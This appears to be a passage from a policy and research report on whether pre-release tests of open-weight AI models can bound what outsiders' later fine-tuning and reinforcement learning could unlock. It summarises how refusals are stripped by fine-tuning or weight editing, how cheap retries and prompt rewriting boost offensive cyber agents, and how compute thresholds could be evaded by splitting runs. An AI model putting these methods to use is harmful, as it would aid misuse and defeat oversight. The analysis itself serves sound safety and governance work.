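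This result comes from one task with rough scoring. An explanation counted as correct if another model judged it close enough in meaning to the reference, so part of the lead may have come from learning what the scoring rewarded. It is still the most direct evidence here that a ceiling based on imitation can be too low.

The testers' demonstrations also determine which method the model learns. Suppose testers demonstrate a 40-step computer intrusion, and the fine-tuned model gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes the intrusion about 13% of the time. If RL finds a ten-step route, a model with the same reliability per step succeeds 60% of the time. More demonstrations of the longer route would not reveal the shorter one. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw RL find shortcuts of this kind in their string-rewriting task.

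Expert demonstrations may also contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them may learn little about recovering from its own. In RL, the model can practise recovering from the mistakes it makes, which may help explain why Zhu and colleagues found that RL-trained agents recovered better after a wrong action.

Imitation is sometimes the stronger test. Wu and colleagues found that SFT on worked solutions made more mathematics problems solvable than the RL algorithm DAPO did. How far imitation can take a model depends on the people or models that write the demonstrations. In a field where experts know much more than the model, their demonstrations may take it further than its own trial and error would. Greenblatt and colleagues expect imitation to be least reliable when the model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task.

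### Running RL before release

To get past the limits of their demonstrations, testers could run RL themselves, starting from the fine-tuned model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on medium-quality demonstrations and then applying RL often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone. The testers would still need problems to train on and a verifier, which is hard to build for laboratory work.

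This gives up much of the reduction in compute that made the original proposal attractive. By the earlier estimate, about 86,000 failed samples would rule out problems that the model could learn in a run with a million rollouts. Doing the run means generating all million rollouts, about 12 times as many, and updating the model as well. Training fewer parameters reduces the memory needed for the updates, but the model still has to generate every answer.

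Testers may also need a separate fine-tuning run for each dangerous skill, because each run trains the model on a particular task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that prompting, by contrast, is convenient because developers can use one "helpful-only" model to evaluate many capabilities.

The run by Sun and colleagues on their invented programming language gives a rough idea of how much compute such a test needs. It used about 1,152 GPU-hours for a four-billion-parameter model and one family of problems. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 29,000 GPU-hours per skill, or about 290,000 for ten skills. By comparison, pretraining on 10,000 chips for three weeks takes about five million chip-hours. A large developer could probably afford the fine-tuning runs, but many outside evaluators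 could not.

The developer still saves some work, because it needs to train only on dangerous tasks and can stop short of the largest run an outsider might attempt. But stopping early brings back the original uncertainty, because a sudden rise like the one Sun and colleagues saw could come just after the trial ends. A later run could also use a better method or better demonstrations.

Like any simulated attack, a trial run therefore gives only a lower bound. It is a better bound than sampling or imitation alone would give, because it includes strategies the model finds for itself. To use it as an upper bound, the developer has to add a margin for the extra effort and better methods outsiders might bring. OpenAI included RL in its pre-release tests of gpt-oss, though it did not start from a base model.

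## Worst-case tests on open-weight releases and what later training did

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the more capable one, gpt-oss-120b, for misuse and tested it in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues published the study in August 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good RL software, the ability to collect data on dangerous tasks and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on the released one. To simulate it, they used the RL system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

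OpenAI judged the results mainly against o3, one of its closed models. It had already decided that o3 fell short of the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after hostile training, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below "High" too.

### Biology

The researchers first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. They then used RL to train it to answer biology questions with a web browser. The training data included public and internal datasets, as well as a set made for the study, in which o3 had inserted errors into published laboratory protocols for the model to find. They added this set because the model trailed human experts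 most at finding such errors.

The original model scored zero on a test of long written answers because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. The trained version still fell short of the expert baseline of 54% on a test of finding mistakes in protocols. It scored about one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four more tests supplied by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. The study's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 therefore fits the results on OpenAI's biology tests better than those on SecureBio's.

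Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. A developer learns little about a base model from either, because a base model has no refusal training for an outsider to undo, and an outsider can give any model a browser. The study doesn't separate out how much RL improved the model's knowledge of biology or its reasoning about it, which a ceiling on a base model would have to cover.

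The researchers also took the model's most common answer from many attempts at each question. This did not help, but majority voting would have missed correct answers that the model gave only rarely.

An outsider might also add knowledge that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet once the researchers had removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without this halving. They suggest that further pretraining on biology may therefore bring an adversary few quick gains. But they compared two different models and did not try further pretraining on gpt-oss itself. They also list missing knowledge among the study's limitations, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning. RL on the model's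 own answers is a poor way to supply such facts, so a test that relies on it could miss what an outsider with a good collection of texts would achieve.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. They trained the model with RL on 264 challenges, mostly from high-school and university competitions, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a terminal, standard security software and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

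The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tried five simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out a whole operation. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. The success with hints suggests that the models could already do some of the steps, so scores for individual steps would have been more informative.

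Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused the security tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing did not help much, because the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills, so a short run on security challenges could improve them only a little more.

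The researchers also tried methods other than RL. They fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and then on the same solutions after gpt-oss had reworded them. In another experiment, the model proposed several commands at each step and chose the best. They report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

Many more attempts per challenge would add more than that. The researchers fitted a curve to the model's results and estimate that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges within 367 attempts. They call the estimate naive, and their formula assumes that the success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. They think a well-funded group could make this many attempts while searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

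By this estimate, a tester who drew 1,024 samples per challenge and had a perfect verifier would have set the ceiling above 75%. The RL-trained model, scored on 12 attempts per challenge, did about as well as the original model, far below that ceiling. So the score claim holds easily for this dangerous skill, but the comparison is rough because it relies on an extrapolated curve and an RL run with few training problems. An adversary with thousands of professional-level challenges to train on might have got much closer to the ceiling.

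### What the gpt-oss result says about a base model

OpenAI had the compute and software to run the later RL, and it did this rather than infer the effect from samples or imitation. The proposal to test a base model by sampling and fine-tuning would skip the RL run, so the study doesn't support relying on those methods alone.

The small gain in cybersecurity does not show that RL would add little to a base model, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL. In the 450-update run by Yue and colleagues, most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 updates, so a tester who started from the model at update 150 would have missed it.

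Those early gains could be large in the areas where gpt-oss still failed. A base model has not been trained to manage its time, use tools or persist with a good approach. These skills matter in almost every long task, and an outsider can train them using harmless tasks. A test that trained a base model only on security challenges might miss much of this improvement unless the training was long and varied.

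The study's estimate could be too low for other reasons, several of which Wallace and colleagues list. Their datasets were small and covered some skills poorly. The security set had many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The agent used simple tools, although other researchers have improved results by letting an agent keep better records of its progress and delegate work to other agents. Wallace and colleagues also used Cybench, a public set of security challenges, to decide when to stop training. This is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but it could end a run before a sudden late improvement like the one Sun and colleagues saw with their invented programming language.

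The conclusion about release depended partly on comparisons with other open-weight models. The trained gpt-oss matched or slightly exceeded the best of them in biology. The researchers had not given those models the same hostile training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what an adversary could already do. The conference version states the conclusion in terms of added harm, saying that Wallace and colleagues believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

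Showing that a release adds little harm beyond what existing models allow doesn't limit the total harm. If each new open-weight model raises the best available score by three points, every release can look minor, but ten releases raise it by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. A ceiling on what RL can unlock concerns the absolute level, so a comparison with rival models can't replace that ceiling.

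### Tests that only remove safeguards

Many attacks on open-weight models are much simpler than the one OpenAI simulated. The attacker removes the refusals and adds no new ability. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide free software for measuring the effect. It removes a model's safeguards either by fine-tuning it on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing the weights to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusing. It then estimates the model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two scores:

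effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant knowledge that the model answers correctly. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. A model with 85% accuracy and 4% compliance scores 0.034. If an attacker raises compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, the score rises to 0.765. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, here 0.731.

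Dombrowski and colleagues applied the toolkit to Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. The alterations hardly changed accuracy in biology, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, so the safety gap grew with size. Meta's safety training had mostly taught the models to refuse requests and had left their knowledge in place.

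The method of attack also affected the quality of the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while editing the weights changed the scores little. A tester who tried only fine-tuning could therefore damage the model and underestimate how capable a more careful attacker's version would be.

The score is a rough measure. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions and complied with every request would score 0.25 without knowing anything useful. Multiplying accuracy by compliance rate also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

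The toolkit would miss the main concern about a base model, which is how much RL could later add. A base model has few refusals to remove, so its safety gap would be close to zero regardless. The unchanged accuracy in these experiments also isn't evidence that further training adds little, because the 51 examples of compliance weren't meant to teach biology.

Developers still have good reason to run such tests, because outsiders often remove refusals. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the creator of one program for doing so said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Removing refusals takes little time or money even for large models. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight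 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which an expert cut refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with about ten hours of work and less than $500 of computing. A developer should therefore base its worst-case estimate on the assumption that outsiders will remove the refusals.

### What $36 of computing can add

A small budget can also improve a model's performance. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100 chip, costing less than $36. The attacker could use only Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and a verifier that confirmed when a challenge was solved, without help from a stronger model or an expert.

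They tried five ways of improving the agent:

- giving it more attempts at each challenge;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the procedure that the agent follows.

On 36 test challenges from a competition for high-school students, the agent initially solved 58% on the first attempt. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%. Part of the gain came from allowing several attempts, since the baseline counted only one. But rewriting the instructions after each failure also beat repeated sampling with the same number of attempts. A sampling test that uses one fixed prompt can therefore underestimate the most a model can do, even if its weights never change.

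The fine-tuning experiment is the closest to RL. The model attempted 54 practice challenges once each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 33 successful attempts. After five passes through these examples, it did better than the original on the test challenges at every number of attempts they measured, up to ten. After ten passes, it was more reliable on the first attempt at the practice challenges, but its solutions were less varied and its scores over many attempts fell. Many RL runs also make models more reliable but less varied. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether any challenge became newly solvable, and a single challenge accounts for nearly three percentage points in a set of 36. Wei and colleagues leave full RL to future work.

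The method that helps an attacker most depends on whether they can retry after a failure. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can retry as often as they like. Someone attacking a login page that locks after several wrong passwords may have only one real try, so they have to make any improvements beforehand. With only eight hours of computing, Wei and colleagues found that retrying and rewriting instructions were the main risks, because training and redesign required too much preparation. That ranking could change for an attacker with millions of dollars, who could afford to train the model until it usually succeeded on the first attempt.

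The Princeton-led team's large gain and OpenAI's small one are compatible. The Princeton challenges were easier, and the Qwen model had not been through OpenAI's extensive RL for agents. The teams also counted gains differently. OpenAI gave both the original and the trained model 12 attempts per challenge, so its comparison excluded the benefit of retrying, whereas Wei and colleagues counted that benefit as part of the attacker's gain. A developer who compared only the headline percentages could conclude that a few dollars of computing achieve more than a professional RL run.

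Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off, and that testers show that it has. The tests of closed models that they reviewed used far fewer attempts than the proposal for base models requires. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per challenge for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes allowed 10 for o1. These are too few attempts to find the rare successes that RL could reinforce, though they may be reasonable for estimating what a user can do with a finished model.

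### Tests of models released in 2026

At least one other major release has since included hostile fine-tuning. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for any one token. The company promotes the model for customers to adapt, so further training is its intended use. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes its own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. One of the outside organisations, FAR.AI, examined weapons-related and cybersecurity skills. The testers also used versions of the model with its refusals suppressed, according to NVIDIA's developer page for the model, *thinkingmachines inkling*.

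Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Like OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss, this is a comparison with other models, so it could be correct even if later RL greatly improved Inkling, as long as the same training would improve the other models as much. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. Ease of adaptation matters because, if two models have the same score, the one that more people can modify may be more dangerous.

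Governments have tested open-weight models too. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 27, 2026. Forkast reports that four days earlier, a joint assessment by British and American government institutes found that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations. An attacker would therefore gain little by removing the safeguards. Testing how the model responds to dangerous requests doesn't show how much a well-funded group could improve it through training, which is the larger question.

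### What outsiders have trained

Some real developers have the budget and skill of OpenAI's assumed adversary, though not its intent. One is Prime Intellect, which further trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work took two months on 512 H200 chips, including preliminary experiments. That is at most about 740,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $3.3 million at the price of roughly $4.50 an hour implied by the Princeton study.

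The project began with SFT on more than six million examples, many containing reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1-0528. A smaller SFT stage taught the model to use tools and work through long tasks. RL followed in mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software repair, with 256 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem.

Z.ai had already released its own post-trained version of the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air. Senghaas and colleagues tested both versions under the same settings, along with the teacher:

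| Benchmark | GLM-4.5-Air, trained by Z.ai | INTELLECT-3 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 84.6 | 90.8 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3 | 74.4 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 | 75.3 |

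The outsiders did better than the original developer on all six tests. Their six-point lead on AIME is only about two questions out of 30, and their one-point leads in science and expert questions could be noise, but their leads in programming and general knowledge are more substantial. If Z.ai had used its own finished model's scores as a ceiling for the base model, that ceiling would have been too low within the same year.

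INTELLECT-3 also beat its teacher in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A tester who relied on imitation and assumed that a student can't exceed the model that wrote its examples would have underestimated INTELLECT-3 on those tests. RL is a likely reason, since programs can reliably check answers in mathematics and programming. But training on selected examples can also take a student past its teacher, and INTELLECT-3's examples came from several sources, so comparing it with its teacher doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

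Senghaas and colleagues publish the scores from before RL only as the start of a plotted curve. Scores generally rose during RL and had not levelled off when training ended, and the researchers expected further gains from continuing. So even this well-funded run doesn't show the limit of what RL can do with GLM-4.5-Air-Base. They also didn't compare the base and final models over hundreds of attempts, so their results don't show whether RL enabled the model to solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

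The INTELLECT-3 run provides a check on how much compute RL before release would take. Scaling up from Sun and colleagues' small model gave an estimate of about 29,000 chip-hours per skill for a 100-billion-parameter model. INTELLECT-3 took about 25 minutes on 480 chips for each update of 4,096 rollouts. At that speed, the 768,000 rollouts in Sun and colleagues' run would take about 37,500 chip-hours. The two figures are close enough to suggest that a large developer can plan such tests with some confidence, although the time depends heavily on how long the answers are.

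Costs should be lower for later outsiders, because Prime Intellect published its training software, recipe and practice tasks along with the model. Outsiders also don't need to own a single large cluster, since the company's earlier *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used RL on computers in different parts of the world. Commercial developers build on open weights too. The software company Cursor based a coding model on Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*.

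### Whether later training has exceeded an estimate

These cases can't show whether an outsider's RL run has exceeded a developer's pre-release worst-case estimate, because none pairs a published estimate with an outsider's result on the same test. INTELLECT-3 has scores from before and after an outsider's training, but they measure general abilities, and the earlier scores were not meant as a ceiling. OpenAI published worst-case results for gpt-oss, but the runs covered here include no outside attempt to beat them with RL on the same dangerous tasks.

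The absence of a known failure is weak evidence that the estimates are sound. Outsiders who publish their work usually report scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Someone who trained a model for an attack would have good reason to keep the result secret. Responsible researchers could check the estimates, but they would need access to restricted tests and enough money for a serious training run, and they might withhold the trained weights, as OpenAI did.

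Attackers may never properly test the gpt-oss estimate, because they now have stronger models to start from. The Decoder reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 24 and Inkling 41 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability when Inkling was released, and the best Chinese open-weight models ranked higher. An adversary with a million dollars would probably choose one of those. Developers of the newer models can use OpenAI's study as an example of how to run a test, but they can't treat its scores as an upper bound for different weights.

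## What regulators, developers and evaluators assume about later training

To address reinforcement learning on published weights, a regulator can track the training runs or require a test before release that accounts for them. Runs are hard to track because they can happen years after release, in any country, and on computers unknown to the original developer. If testing the base model hard bounded what later training could produce, one test at release could replace the tracking. Current rules rely heavily on tests at release, so it matters how well those tests account for what outsiders will do.

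### Rules that count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It is a convenient basis for legal thresholds because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Above a higher threshold of 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, which includes risks to public safety and the risk of losing control of the model.

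A separate rule covers training by outsiders. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a general-purpose model take on a provider's legal duties only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a more flexible test. Regulators judge case by case whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and they generally presume that it does above the one-third threshold. On that reading, they could still act on a small training run that made a model much more dangerous, but modifiers have little reason to expect this from the Commission's own wording.

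The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by that developer, even after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the existing duties continue.

One-third of the original compute is a lot for an RL run. An H100 or H200 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, and real runs stay well below that. Even at the maximum, two of the runs described earlier fall short of the thresholds:

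| Threshold or training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| One-third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| INTELLECT-3, at most | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| One-third of 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Sun and colleagues' run on their invented programming language, at most | 4.1 × 10^21 |

According to Freshfields, the two thresholds in the table also apply when a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. Sun and colleagues used about an eighth of the lower threshold to take a model from solving none of a family of problems to solving all of them. The INTELLECT-3 project would have stayed under the threshold for any original model that took 10^25 operations or more. Because the threshold depends on the original model's compute, the same project could exceed it for an original model that took less compute.

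A lower threshold would create other problems. To catch a run like Sun and colleagues' on a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold would have to be about 0.04% of the original compute, which would impose heavy duties on many small companies and university groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that a modifier who crosses the threshold for a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission. Someone training a model for an attack would ignore the rule at any threshold.

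Outsiders can also divide the training among several groups or locations. If three groups in turn each add 20% of the original compute, the final model has had 60% more training, although no single modification reaches one-third. A single group can also spread its run over machines in several places, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. This works better for RL than for pretraining because much of RL is sampling answers, which separate machines can do with little communication. An inspector who looked only for large data centres would miss such a run.

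### What the EU Code requires before and after release

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting describe it as a voluntary tool in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. Tse and colleagues point out that open licences don't exempt a systemic-risk model from testing.

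Developers who sign the Code must bring out the model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that at least match what the relevant misuse actors could do. The list of example techniques includes prompting, tools, more compute at test time and fine-tuning, but doesn't mention RL. The duty to match misuse actors should still include RL wherever those actors could run it, and Prime Intellect has published the software to do so.

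The developer still has to decide which attackers its elicitation should match. For attempts to steal unreleased weights, the Code describes a non-state attacker with roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million, but it gives no such numbers for elicitation. At $4.50 an hour, $1 million buys about 220,000 chip-hours, more than seven times the earlier estimate of 29,000 for training a 100-billion-parameter model in one dangerous skill. A developer who assumed attackers with these resources would need to do serious training runs, as sampling alone would not match them.

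Actual tests have been much lighter than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's requirement. It records, for example, flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts have about a 0.5% chance of revealing an ability that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

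The Code comes closest to the idea of a ceiling in its rules on accepting risk. Developers define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities and must leave a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code does not specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it. Past accuracy is little help so far, because nobody has compared a published worst-case estimate with an outsider's later result on the same test.

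Developers must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk. The developer of an open-weight model could write that its reasons no longer hold if anyone trains the model past a specific score on a specific test. This would commit the developer in advance to a margin for later training.

Developers must monitor a released model until they retire it from the market. Suggested methods include watching software repositories, public forums and known malware. Developers must also update their risk report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training, or if better evaluation methods suggest the old assessment was wrong. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months.

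These duties fit open-weight models poorly. The six-monthly update isn't required if the model's capabilities haven't changed, and it is unclear whether an outsider's variant counts as a change. The Code's definition of a model includes versions fine-tuned for different purposes but doesn't specify who did the fine-tuning. Monitoring can end when the developer stops offering the model, even though downloaded copies will still work. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but none of these measures affects copies already downloaded.

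A developer can skip the independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks and have no known differences that would foreseeably raise the risk. But two base models with the same single-attempt score can respond very differently to RL, and a developer who never measured pass@k wouldn't know of the difference.

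The Code gives regulators some warning about new training methods. Developers should report material changes in the risk landscape, such as techniques that make distributed training more efficient or feasible. These reports could show the AI Office which kinds of outside training are becoming practical, but they won't reveal any particular run.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

Large developers have also written their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists their shared features, including capability thresholds, security for the weights, limits on access, and conditions for halting deployment or development. Developers also say they intend to test models without underestimating their full capabilities. Security and access limits lose their purpose when a developer publishes the weights, so the safety of an open release depends much more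 on the capability thresholds and testing.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how Google DeepMind tests whether a model could cause severe harm and adds protections if it could. If the scores are low enough, the company can make an "inability" argument, that the model can't do the harm and so needs no protections. The company's researchers concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers, so when they test safeguards, they give the attacking team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. A developer could likewise give its testers more computing power than any likely attacker has, but the testers still couldn't use training methods that nobody has invented yet.

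Several protections in this approach, including monitoring, restricting access to vetted users and securing the weights, work only while the company keeps the model on its own computers. The company also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but outsiders can undo this training once they have the weights. The researchers say that removing a dangerous ability would be ideal but has so far proved technically elusive. They also suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly fixing flaws in critical infrastructure. These defences could still help after an open release. The approach sets no limit on how far outsiders could improve published weights, for any period.

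The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy required full testing again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations. The tests included forecasting and elicitation under attacker scenarios, and the chief executive and a responsible officer reviewed the results. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these triggers may no longer apply. They suit a company that can limit access to its model after a bad result, but outsiders who fine-tune published weights for six months have no reason to tell the developer.

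*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies an assumption that such policies share, often called a safety buffer. They assume that tests will detect warning signs early enough for the developer to act before a dangerous ability appears. The first Anthropic policy and Google DeepMind's framework discussed the buffer openly, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied on it implicitly. The buffer only has to last until the next test if the model is closed, but it has to cover all later training if the weights are published, because the developer can't withdraw them after a worse result. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ran hostile RL itself rather than relying only on a buffer, but that study also shows only what OpenAI's own methods achieved at the time.

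In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute could find no published safety framework from some developers. Z.AI has since written one for open weights with Concordia AI, and of these documents it covers training by outsiders most directly. In it, Tse and colleagues want developers to set danger thresholds at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. They recommend full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and modified versions of it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. They set no date after which outsiders' versions no longer count toward that risk. They accept that if later evidence moves a released model into their highest risk category, any response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

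### Whether any test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Testers can prove that a model is able to do a task by getting it to do it, but if it fails, they may only have used the wrong method. Barnett and Thiergart say testers have no principled way to know whether they have brought out the best a model can do.

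Their main example comes from cybersecurity. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in software, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common programming error that lets an attacker overwrite memory. Researchers in Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when they allowed several. Nobody had changed the weights, so an upper bound on the model's ability based on the first test would have been far too low even without further training.

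The example shows how wrong a careless test can be, but it is weaker evidence that every test must fail, because better testing uncovered the missing ability. Results on later training support Barnett and Thiergart more strongly, because a tester who stopped Sun and colleagues' run early would have had no reliable sign of the later sudden rise.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that to assess misuse, testers only need to get more out of a model than attackers can, not find the most it could ever do. This is possible in principle if testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. Publishing the weights essentially removes these advantages. A developer may still have more money and skill than most attackers, but perhaps not more than a hostile state.

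Clymer takes almost the opposite position in his post for Redwood Research. He defines a capability evaluation as producing an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer replaces the likely attackers with a team at least as dangerous and sees what that team can achieve. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably have more people and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model.

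This argument works for what Clymer calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. It fails if training methods keep improving, because a developer probably can't find a team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The team can stay ahead of the lone terrorists by adopting new methods as researchers publish them, but then it has to run the test again. Clymer therefore recommends forecasting improvements and repeating evaluations, provided the software stays secure on the developer's servers so that the developer can respond when a result gets worse.

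For open weights, the two positions are closer than they sound, because neither supports treating a test at release as a permanent ceiling. Clymer's argument allows a temporary ceiling against attackers of limited skill who use methods known at the time. Nobody has measured how long such a ceiling would last. The INTELLECT-3 project beat the original developer's version of the model within a year, which suggests that a ceiling based on ordinary post-training can expire in months. A ceiling based on hostile training with a large budget might last longer.

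Google DeepMind's researchers are more hopeful about forecasting, though they call the right amount of elicitation an open question. They assume that general AI capabilities won't jump suddenly if computing and research effort grow gradually. The sudden rise in Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this, because it concerned one narrow family of problems. But a dangerous skill can also be narrow, so steady progress in general ability offers limited reassurance about what a specialised RL run might do.

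Casper and colleagues think open-weight models need to be tested after deliberate tampering, but in March 2026 they knew of only one leading open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a fine-tuning study for Inkling. There is still no standard procedure for such tests, and Casper and colleagues warn that this may tempt developers to add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they choose.

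A thorough search for the worst case takes a lot of compute because an attacker can vary the learning rate, the number of steps, the algorithm and the training data, and nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. Five choices for each of these four settings give 625 combinations. At 29,000 chip-hours each, trying them all for one skill would take about 18 million chip-hours, more than three times the five million in the earlier pretraining example. A real test has to leave out most combinations, and an attacker needs only one of those to work.

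### What the remedies cost

Developers and regulators have four main ways to deal with a test result that may be too low. The costs below are based on the earlier estimate for ten dangerous skills in a 100-billion-parameter model, at $4.50 per chip-hour.

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Keeps back some models that would have been safe | Nobody can widen it |
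| Repeated tests | About $1.3 million a round | They can give a warning but can't undo the release |
| Staged release | Delay, and less access for researchers and users | The developer can't return to an earlier stage |
| RL as part of the test | About $1.3 million, plus verifiers and security | A later run can't change the decision |

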